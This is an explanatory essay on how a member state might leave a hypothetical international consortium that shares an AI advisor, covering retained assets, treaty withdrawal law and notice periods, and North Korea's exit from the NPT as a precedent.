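# Withdrawal, breakout and retained knowledge when a member leaves an international AI consortium

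## A shared AI advisor and what its members hold

An international AI consortium is a body through which several states jointly own, fund and govern one advanced AI system. No such consortium exists, but researchers proposed several in 2025 and 2026. They wrote at length about who would join and pay, but very little about how a member would leave or what it would still have afterward.

The effects of a member's departure depend largely on what the AI system does. Suppose it is a shared advisor that answers members' questions better than any human expert and takes no other action. A ministry asks why a vaccine plant keeps losing batches, or how to lay out a chip factory, and gets a written reply. Published designs tend to involve broader systems. For instance, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is about AI that could do essentially all economically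 useful work more cheaply than people can. Departure is easier to study with an advisor that only writes, because nearly everything a member gets from it is text that the member can keep.

A few real bodies could be mistaken for a consortium of this kind. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries back it, and it has public computing time and, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), €800 million in private pledges over five years. It is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so it has no model to share yet. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Its purpose is international cooperation and governance,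 according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), so it differs from a consortium that builds a model together.

### Why states might pool one

The simplest reason to share a model is cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so states that would each have paid to train their own can split the cost of one. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own.

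Estimates of the cost of developing advanced AI differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected $6.6 billion for the leading training run of 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading computing cluster. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that a coalition project without the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years. That total covers an entire organisation, including roughly 3 million chips with their data centres ($275–300 billion), staff ($65 billion) and payments to maintain the support of voters and host regions ($80 billion). Leicht also doubts that any group of governments will spend the money. A state that left a consortium and started again alone would face roughly these costs, minus the value of whatever it could take with it.

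States also fear losing access to systems that they do not own. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They argue that mid-sized economies must either depend on rented foreign systems, which others may withdraw, or do without them and fall behind. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut every foreign national off from one of its models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, use this episode to argue for a partnership that would guarantee its members access to its own models. The guarantee would cover only members, so if a state left, its former partners could shut it out.

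### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete design is "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that states founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system. Forethought had already examined that precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). "Intelsat for AGI" describes itself as work in progress and says many of its specifics are probably wrong, so its numbers serve best as a worked example.

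The body's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that agree not to train their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be sold to later members. Companies could also buy non-voting equity.

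On these figures, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. If engineers can make the scheme work, Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them. The data centres would be spread across several founding countries, with half of the computing capacity in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could disable the centres. The stated purpose of both measures is to guard against the United States taking full control once the project has succeeded, and they have little bearing on a small member's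 withdrawal.

The plain-English draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal has no clause on withdrawal, meaning a member's own decision to end its membership, as distinct from expulsion, suspension or breaking the rules while staying in. The draft also omits the kill switches, the split weights and the separate vote of the founders, which appear only in the proposal. Under the draft, the organisation owns the models and its other intellectual property. Forethought presents the text as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first, so a later treaty could add a withdrawal clause.

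*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, has a withdrawal article that requires 12 months' notice before a withdrawal takes legal effect. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that even for restrictive treaties of this kind, how they end has received little attention.

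Forethought's draft suggests, though only as a guess, what a former member would keep. If it counted as an ordinary non-member in good standing, it could still buy access to any models the organisation opened to outsiders, and it would receive a small share of the profits. It would lose its influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists among the benefits of membership. It would stay in good standing only while it trained no model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without permission. If it broke that rule to build a replacement for what it had lost, it would also lose its remaining model access and profit share, along with all AI-related trade.

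### The Oxford blueprint

Forethought builds its project around the United States. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, instead proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little to keep up with the leaders alone. The partnership is meant to make them less dependent on the United States and China. Members would pool computers, researchers and data in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. The blueprint leaves the list of members, voting shares and terms of exit to the founding governments.

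How members get access to the models matters more to a departing member than any voting rule, and they leave that choice open. In an endnote they say that the founders would decide whether to license the models, have a central body run them and give members access, release them openly, or combine these. With open release, a former member keeps everything published before it left and loses only what comes later. With central operation, it keeps the answers it has already received. Licensing could resemble either, depending on whether the licence gives the member a working copy or only lets it use someone else's. They assume licensing for illustration, without settling whether members would hold a copy.

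Project Tapestry is at the generous end of this range. It is a plan by the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, for a consortium of institutions rather than states, and it was still taking shape in 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), each participant would receive the shared base model and continue training it on its own data. One of the organisers, Christopher Nguyễn, wanted the architecture to ensure that nobody could take part and "then have things yanked" away. A participant that left Tapestry would keep a working model, whereas a founder that left Forethought's organisation would keep an encrypted fragment. The shared advisor resembles Forethought's design in this respect, since members question a system that none of them can run alone.

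### Five things a member may hold

A departing member would first lose live access, the ability to put new questions to the shared advisor. The other members can end this access within minutes by closing an account, though deciding to do so may take longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses a US-led partnership with allied countries, considers a consensus rule requiring all participating states to agree on any decision. Under such a rule, a member serving out its notice period could veto its own early cut-off, whereas a small founder in Forethought's scheme could not, because it would hold about 2% of the votes.

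Keys, or shares of the weights, are harder to recover and hardly worth recovering. The other members cannot retrieve a share from a vault in a foreign capital, but one of nine shares cannot unlock the model on its own. They can also re-encrypt the model and issue new shares only to themselves. A key to a kill switch would let a former member stop the advisor without being able to consult it, so the others would presumably want to replace the kill-switch keys before the notice period ended.

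A host member, meaning one with the consortium's computers on its territory, could keep those computers after leaving, because it controls the land, the power supply and the police around the building. Its partners can disable the machines remotely if they built in the means to do so, but they cannot remove them without force. Even without the advisor's weights, a host that regained control of the chips could train its own model. To address this risk, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a withdrawing state remove its large chip clusters under supervision. Its notes also mention placing key infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

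Each member also accumulates an answer archive, a stored record of its questions and the answers it received. The archive is codified knowledge, meaning that it is written down and others can copy it without the author's help. If it is stored only on the consortium's servers, a departing member loses it along with live access. If the member has kept copies at home, as any careful ministry would, the other members cannot take them back. They can insist on deletion as a surviving obligation, one that still binds a state after its membership ends, but they would have no sure way to check that every copy was gone. The former member could also try to use the archive to build a substitute by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

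The last holding is trained staff. People who have worked on the advisor, or with it every day, pick up tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, and that people pass on through practice and contact. Engineers keep this knowledge after the consortium ends their secondments and cancels their passes. Leicht relies on this when proposing that a new project hire researchers from the American laboratories, who would bring their former employers' methods with them, though the same essay warns that less knowledge may spread this way as laboratories wall off their teams. Abecassis and colleagues add that frontier developers protect their work mainly through trade secrets and seldom through patents, which makes what their staff know even more valuable. The remaining members can try to keep the staff by offering them jobs. An engineer who has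 spent three years at the consortium's main site may have a family there and more interesting work than any on offer at home.

Retained knowledge is whatever a former member can still use after live access ends. It consists of the archive, any other documents, and the skills of the people who actually come back.

### Member M

In an invented example, Member M is one of nine members of a consortium that runs a shared AI advisor. Over three years, M has received 100,000 written answers from the advisor, about 90 a day. It has 40 engineers on secondment to the consortium and hosts none of the computers.

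If the answers average 1,000 words, M's archive comes to 100 million words. As plain text, that is less than a gigabyte and fits on a memory stick one official could carry home. If the consortium divided its weights as Forethought suggests, M would also hold one of nine shares, which it could use only with five other founders. On the day its withdrawal took effect, M would have no live access, no machines and a useless share, but it would still have the archive and any of the 40 engineers who chose to return.

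What M keeps might be worth a great deal or very little. The archive answers questions that M thought of while it was a member, and M's problems will change. But some of those 100,000 answers may explain how to build things, and a few may bear on how to build an AI system. The value of what remains determines M's outside option, which is what M would have if it left or if it and its partners reached no agreement. It therefore affects how seriously the other eight take a threat to leave. It also affects the prospects of breakout, an open move by a state to build for itself a capability that an agreement had restricted or pooled. M's breakout time would run from the decision to attempt this until M had a stated level of capability of its own, and good records and experienced people might shorten it by years or hardly at all. Which of the five holdings, if any, would let M do alone what it could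 do as a member?

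## The legal right to leave and the notice a leaver must give

Member M remains a member until its withdrawal takes legal effect, so it can still question the advisor and still owes its share of the costs. Whether M may leave, and how much notice it must give, depends on the consortium's treaty and, where the treaty has no rule, on the general law of treaties.

### Withdrawal, suspension, expulsion and breach

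Withdrawal is a member's own decision to end its membership. It normally leaves the treaty in force among the remaining parties, as Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012).

A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it for a time but remains a party. Finke recounts that Russia announced it was suspending New START, a treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons, and alleged American non-compliance. The other members decide whether to expel a state. Rashica, who surveys how states lose membership of international organisations, gives the example of South Africa, which the UN General Assembly recommended expelling but the UN never expelled. A state may also break a treaty's rules and remain a party. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, from which no party has ever withdrawn.

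Whether a member has left lawfully or committed a serious breach determines what the other members may do in return. If a member commits a serious breach, the others can suspend the treaty or end it in their relations with that member, provided they all agree. They have no such remedy against a member that leaves lawfully.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, so a member that wanted to leave would have to rely on the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the main set of rules on agreements between states. Those rules also apply to treaties that set up international organisations, subject to each organisation's own rules, according to Legal Cheek's *Will a Brexit from the UN be next*.

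Article 54 of the Convention allows a state to leave a treaty either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Without an exit clause, M would need the agreement of all eight of its partners, and any of them could demand something in return, such as the deletion of M's answer archive. Under Article 44, a state must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties allow otherwise, so M could not keep its live access while dropping a promise not to train its own models.

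If its partners refused, M would turn to Article 56. Under that article, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

That wording was a compromise, which Helfer traces to a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that such treaties should end only by mutual agreement, with exceptions for some kinds, such as alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock rejected this general presumption and sorted treaties by type. Under his scheme, states could leave treaties on technical or scientific cooperation and treaties that set up international organisations, but not treaties on peace, disarmament or boundaries.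 His lists divided the Commission, and the final text doesn't mention types of treaty.

Forethought's draft would fit on both of Waldock's lists. It sets up an organisation to provide a technical service, which favours a right to leave. It also restricts who may train large models, much as a disarmament treaty restricts weapons, and that counts against such a right. The case for an implied right would be fairly strong for a consortium that only ran a shared advisor. It would weaken the more the members had also promised not to build.

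A 1997 dispute shows what evidence counts. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. The Committee considered the omission deliberate because other human rights treaties negotiated at the time had exit clauses. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever their government did, and that the covenant lacked the temporary character typical of treaties that states may leave. M's partners could also argue that the omission was deliberate, since nine governments with legal departments are unlikely to have forgotten so common a clause. M could reply that access to an advisor is a benefit for governments and that Forethought presents its text as an interim arrangement. M probably has the better argument, but even if it won, it would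 still have to wait twelve months before leaving.

Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight eastern European states left the World Health Organization in the same era, although neither body's founding treaty had an exit clause. According to *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal* (Zuccari, 2026), the organisations treated them as "inactive members" rather than former ones. Helfer adds that the states soon came back, accepted that description and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. Other departures met open objections. In 1971, Senegal announced that it was leaving two conventions on the law of the sea because, it said, they profited richer countries. The United Kingdom refused to accept that the notice had any effect. A small consortium member with 2% of the votes might well make the same complaint and could expect a similar answer.

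If M left without the right to do so, it would remain a party to the treaty, probably in breach. Under Article 60, an unauthorised repudiation is a material breach, so the other eight members could, if unanimous, suspend the part of the treaty that gives M access while holding M to the rest. M's ministries would still have the archive. It is also unsettled whether Article 56 binds states outside the Convention, and the United States, which would hold 52% of Forethought's organisation, has never ratified the Convention.

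M might instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 permits this only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke thinks a likely case is that a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. That could transform a promise to hold back. The argument fits a consortium less well, because M would still owe the same money for the same service, even if a rival offered a better one. M would also struggle to show that governments signing an AI treaty had not foreseen rapid change in AI.

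A claim under Article 62 would also be slow. M would have to notify the other parties of its reasons, and they would have at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objected, they would all have to seek a settlement, and if they found none within twelve months, any of them could start a formal conciliation procedure.

Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from performing the treaty but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations that performance has already created. M would therefore still owe any contributions that fell due while it was a member, but Article 70 would not require it to hand back answers it received lawfully. It is less clear whether M would have to keep those answers secret. M could argue that a promise of confidentiality is a continuing duty that ends when it leaves, while its partners could argue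 that the duty attached to each answer when M received it and so survives. Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so the drafters could avoid this dispute by listing the obligations that survive withdrawal.

### Article X of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

Governments drafting an exit clause for a treaty on a powerful technology would probably start from Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). Most states have promised under this treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. To withdraw, a party must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have endangered its "supreme interests".

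Each phrase narrows the right to leave. The events must be extraordinary, so ordinary disappointment with the treaty is not enough. They must relate to the treaty's subject matter, so a state could not leave over a quarrel about fishing or trade. They must also have already endangered the country's most important interests, which is a much stricter test than inconvenience. The state must then give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, including a statement of the events it relies on.

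Article X does not make clear who decides whether those reasons are good enough. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) argues that the Security Council and the other parties may judge them. Bunn and Timerbaev both helped negotiate the treaty, and their case rests largely on its drafting.

The NPT's withdrawal clause began with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States first proposed a list of specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and a test by a country outside the treaty. They also wanted a departing state to be able to call a conference to assess the situation. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, preferred a general right based on sovereignty and wanted to avoid hinting that the clause was about China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events"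 and dropped the conference. When the American and Soviet delegations reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a departing state give its reasons and notify the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev infer from these additions that the departing state was not meant to be the only judge. They also cite Egypt's delegate, who told the negotiating committee that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion.

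The United States took the opposite position at the treaty's 2005 review conference, where it called withdrawal a "sovereign right". The text partly supports this, because the departing state itself "decides" whether its interests are in jeopardy, and its statement need only describe the events "it regards" as the cause. The drafting history is also weaker evidence than Bunn and Timerbaev take it to be, because it supports a right for the Security Council to discuss a withdrawal rather than a power to cancel it. When Brazil and Romania asked why the Council should receive a notice, the American delegate replied that it was important for the Council to discuss a situation that could affect international peace.

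The disagreement has limited practical importance because the Council's authority to restrain a departing state comes from the UN Charter, which covers any threat to the peace, and would exist even if Article X did not mention the Council. Using that authority takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. North Korea, the only state to have invoked the article, gave notice in 1993 and again in 2003. The Council did not order it to stay in the treaty either time, largely because China would not agree, according to Bunn and Timerbaev.

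A consortium that copied Article X would therefore need someone to judge whether a member's reasons for leaving qualify. M might want to leave because the fees had doubled or because its questions always went to the back of the queue, and neither reason looks much like an extraordinary event. If the consortium's own board judged the reasons under Forethought's voting shares, the United States alone could reject them. An outside arbitrator would be fairer to M. Alternatively, the drafters could let members leave without giving reasons, as the *Paris Agreement* on climate change does.

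### How long a leaver must wait

Notice periods vary even among treaties on nuclear weapons. The *START Treaty* of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range arsenals, has a clause almost identical to Article X but requires six months' notice instead of three. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) requires twelve months.

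| Treaty | Notice | Must the leaver give reasons? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | Yes | Notice must also go to the UN Security Council |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | Yes | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 12 months | No | No notice in a party's first three years |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 12 months | Yes | A state in an armed conflict when the notice expires stays in until it is no longer party to the conflict |

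(Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty text gives three.)

Organisations that provide services to their members differ even more in the notice they require. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund let a member leave at any time, effective the day the Fund receives its notice. The convention that governs international civil aviation requires a year's notice.

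Unusually, Finke derives a notice period from the technology. The proposed treaty would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and would last five years, with a possible extension of two. To set the notice, Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke puts the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre at about four months and therefore recommends four months' notice. This is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined. Finke assumes that the signatories could neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's expansion, and accepts that construction might become faster.

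Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the controversial withdrawals from other arms treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is weak support for omitting the clause because, by Finke's own account, any party could end it with two years' notice after an initial term, several parties violated it, and Japan eventually gave notice. Finke also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, which suggests that a state that cannot leave lawfully might cheat instead.

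Four months makes sense for a treaty of limits because the departing state must keep obeying the cap while a rival builds, so the notice period should be no longer than the rival's build-up takes. In a consortium that shares an advisor, M would keep its access to the advisor during the notice period. At its usual rate of about 90 questions a day, it would collect roughly 11,000 more answers in four months and 33,000 in twelve. It would also have good reason to ask faster than usual, and to ask about whatever it expected to need after leaving. A long notice period could therefore help the leaver, whereas in an arms treaty it protects the other parties.

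The armed-conflict rule in the nuclear ban treaty would cause the same problem. It is meant to stop a state at war from escaping the treaty's limits by withdrawing. In a consortium treaty, it would also let a member at war, perhaps with another member, keep using the advisor.

The remaining members would still want long notice for other reasons. They would have to cover M's contributions and replace its 40 engineers, which could easily take a year. If M were a host member, they would also need somewhere else to run the advisor, and the time it takes to build a data centre is a sensible guide to how much notice that would require. An initial period with no right to leave, as in the Paris Agreement, could protect the first investment, although the Agreement's three years would be too short for the four-year project that Leicht costed.

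One notice period can hardly serve all these purposes, so the treaty could set a different period for each. M might have to keep paying for twelve months after giving notice. Its live access might drop to a fixed daily quota immediately and end after a few weeks. The drafters would have to include these terms from the start, because Article 70 releases the parties from their duties only when the withdrawal takes effect. Otherwise, the other members would owe M full access until that day. Article 57 allows them to suspend a treaty for one member, but only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, and M would be unlikely to consent.

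Under Article 68, M could also revoke its notice at any time before it took effect. South Africa and Gambia both announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court but did not complete the process. If M revoked its notice after the consortium had reduced its access, the consortium would have to restore that access, so a treaty that cuts off access early would also need a rule for a member that decides to stay.

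## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon less than four years after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which makes it the obvious precedent for a member that leaves an agreement on a powerful technology and then develops that technology independently. How far the comparison applies to Member M depends on what capabilities North Korea already had when it left and where it got them.

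### From Soviet training to the first test

After the Korean War, North Korea signed several agreements with the Soviet Union on training its nuclear specialists, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a research reactor and help set up a research centre, which North Korea built at Yongbyon. The reactor probably started up in 1967. In 1974 North Korea joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear work. In 1977 it accepted inspections of the Soviet reactor.

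In 1979 North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) began building another reactor at Yongbyon, which it designed itself to run on uranium from its own mines. The reactor started operating in 1986. North Korea had joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, apparently without enthusiasm. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, cites wide reports that the Soviet Union would supply the power reactors North Korea wanted only if it joined, but those reactors were never delivered.

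NPT members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. Fischer gives the deadline as 18 months after joining, or mid-1987 for North Korea. North Korea's agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, almost five years late. Meanwhile, from about 1987, it was building a plant at Yongbyon that could separate plutonium, which can be used in weapons, from spent reactor fuel.

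IAEA inspectors arrived in May 1992, and North Korea told them that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. By July their samples had cast doubt on this, because the plutonium and the waste matched neither the declared history nor each other, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency could not tell whether any undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. It asked to visit two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites and that the agency had relied on information from a third party.

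The IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea then held talks with the United States, and on 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the withdrawal.

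The dispute over inspections continued, and in May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its own reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's operating history. On 10 June the IAEA's board stopped all technical assistance except medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, under which it froze its main facilities in return for oil and the promise of two new power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which held for eight years.

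The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea broke down in a dispute over uranium enrichment, a different route to weapons material from the plutonium production it had frozen. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea denied having admitted it. The US-led organisation that ran the deal stopped its oil deliveries to North Korea, and in late December North Korea cut the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and ordered its inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, with effect from the next day. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

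### Whether the notice of 1993 still counted

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in 2003 North Korea gave one day. It argued that it had already served the rest, because it had given notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months ended. *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), from the state news agency KCNA, accordingly declares an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal. If this argument was right, North Korea could have left on one day's notice at any time in the preceding nine and a half years.

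Bunn and Timerbaev reject this argument. In their view, North Korea revoked its notice in June 1993, and the notice had no effect for the next ten years. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention gives them some support, since it provides for revoking a notice but has no procedure for pausing one. North Korea's argument also conflicts with the purpose of the notice period, which is to give the Security Council time to respond. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that the 2003 announcement left the Council a single day.

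Relying on the 1993 notice also weakened North Korea's case for leaving. In that notice, it complained of a joint US-South Korean military exercise and of bias among the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that the exercise was one of many, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. By 2003 North Korea had a weightier complaint, that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States had singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. But events of 2002 could hardly justify a notice from 1993, so North Korea would have had to give a new notice and wait three months to rely on them.

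Other lawyers think North Korea broke the notice rule but still left the treaty. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads the three months' notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. A state that could show harm from the short notice might then claim reparation, but the withdrawal could still be valid. Kirgis also thinks each party judges its own reasons for leaving, subject perhaps to a duty of good faith that the treaty assigns nobody to enforce. Le Mon (2006), in *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing*, builds on this to conclude that the withdrawal probably took effect once three months had passed. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, called this the generally held view at the time and gave the date as 10 April 2003.

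This reading seems the most sensible because it denies North Korea the benefit of its shortcut without keeping it in the treaty forever over a defect that a three-month wait would have cured. It also makes the argument about the 1993 notice much less important, since that argument then affects only whether North Korea was still a member in the first three months of 2003. An objection to North Korea's reasons has larger consequences, because if those reasons were inadequate and other states were entitled to judge them, North Korea never left the treaty.

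### Why the treaty's members have not settled its status

No meeting of the treaty's members has decided whether North Korea is still one of them. On 9 April 2003, the day before the three-month notice period expired, the Security Council expressed concern but took no other action. Du Preez and Potter report that China had already held up a critical statement because it thought the statement would complicate diplomacy. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the chair put North Korea's nameplate to one side.

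Governments have since described North Korea as either a party to the treaty or a former party, depending on the occasion. Le Mon found that the Security Council urged North Korea to "return" to the treaty in July 2006, but referred to its "obligations" under the treaty that October. The US State Department's 2006 list of treaties in force still included North Korea as a party.

The International Peace Institute offers several reasons for this reluctance. If North Korea might come back, its former partners would prefer to have no official withdrawal on record that others could cite. Recognising the withdrawal would also oblige them to respond. Doing nothing would imply that a state may prepare a weapons programme as a member and then leave, while imposing a penalty would punish the use of a right that Article X grants. By recognising the withdrawal, they would also acknowledge a new kind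 of nuclear-armed state, one that had acquired its weapons after promising not to.

The legal status of North Korea's withdrawal was still unsettled in 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026) counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties but notes that its withdrawal is legally contested. That year's review conference ended without agreement. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. In September 2026, North Korea's vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's status as a nuclear weapons state was permanently fixed, in law as well as in fact, according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

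### How leaving the treaty ended the inspections

North Korea's duty to accept inspectors came from its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992). Article 26 keeps that agreement in force for as long as North Korea is party to the NPT. North Korea's March 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT did not end the agreement, and the IAEA's director general wrote to North Korea on the day of the notice that safeguards would continue until a withdrawal took effect. The agreement also did not depend on IAEA membership, so the agency considered it still binding after North Korea left the agency in June 1994.

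A completed withdrawal from the NPT ended the whole safeguards agreement, including the IAEA's rights over plutonium that North Korea had produced as a member. In its statement of January 2003, North Korea declared itself free of the safeguards agreement as a consequence of leaving the treaty. The IAEA's board still found the country in further breach in February, which fits the view that the withdrawal did not take effect until April.

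The 1977 agreement covered the Soviet-supplied research reactor whether or not North Korea belonged to the NPT, and the 1992 agreement only suspended it. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, therefore argues that the 1977 agreement should have revived in 2003. In practice it has stayed dormant. North Korea had expelled the inspectors, so a surviving obligation to admit them had little value without a way to enforce it.

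The IAEA has avoided ruling on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. Its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the agency is not itself a party to the treaty and so cannot determine who belongs to it. The agency's country page, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, still lists the 1992 safeguards agreement with a start date and no end date.

### What North Korea held in 2003

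The Soviet Union contributed mainly a research reactor and training, long before North Korea joined the NPT. The IAEA dates an "indigenous" phase of the programme from 1979, when work began on the reactor that later produced the plutonium. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* lists the facilities that North Korea unfroze at the end of 2002, and almost all of them belong to this later phase.

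| Holding in January 2003 | Main source | When North Korea acquired it |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment** | | |
| Research reactor | Soviet Union | 1960s |
| Smaller Yongbyon reactor | Own design | Built 1979–86 |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Own programme | Built in the same period |
| Plutonium separation plant | Own programme | Begun about 1987, after joining the NPT |
| Two larger reactors, unfinished | Own programme | Begun in the 1980s |
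| Enrichment equipment, amount unknown | Reported help from Pakistan | Disputed in 2003 |
| **Nuclear material** | | |
| Natural uranium | Own mines | From the 1970s or earlier |
| Separated plutonium | Own reactor and plant | Before the freeze of 1994 |
| Spent fuel in storage | Own reactor | Unloaded in 1994 |
| **People** | | |
| Scientists and engineers | Soviet training, then practice at home | From the 1950s |

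The reactor was North Korea's "own design" in the sense that no supplier provided it, whereas the Soviet Union had supplied the earlier one. North Korean engineers could still have learned from published work on reactors of the same general type, which Britain and France had operated since the 1950s. They had also spent more than a decade running and upgrading the Soviet reactor. The International Peace Institute judges that by the early 1980s North Korea had the trained people, the uranium and the practical experience for a programme of its own. Soviet help probably mattered most in training people, and inspectors could not have taken back what those people had learned.

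There is less evidence of illicit supply. Du Preez and Potter mention reports that North Korea and Pakistan had cooperated on missiles and enrichment technology. In 2003 outsiders could not establish how advanced any enrichment programme was. North Korea did not need an enrichment programme, because its plutonium came from its own reactor.

### Whether withdrawal gave North Korea the bomb

North Korea may have had a bomb before it left the NPT. In January 2003, a State Department official told Kerr that American intelligence agencies believed North Korea had already made one or two weapons from plutonium produced before the freeze. Publicly, the CIA said only that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or two. The stored fuel contained enough for several more. Whether or not it had built a weapon, North Korea had acquired the material, the plant and the specialists while it was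 a member.

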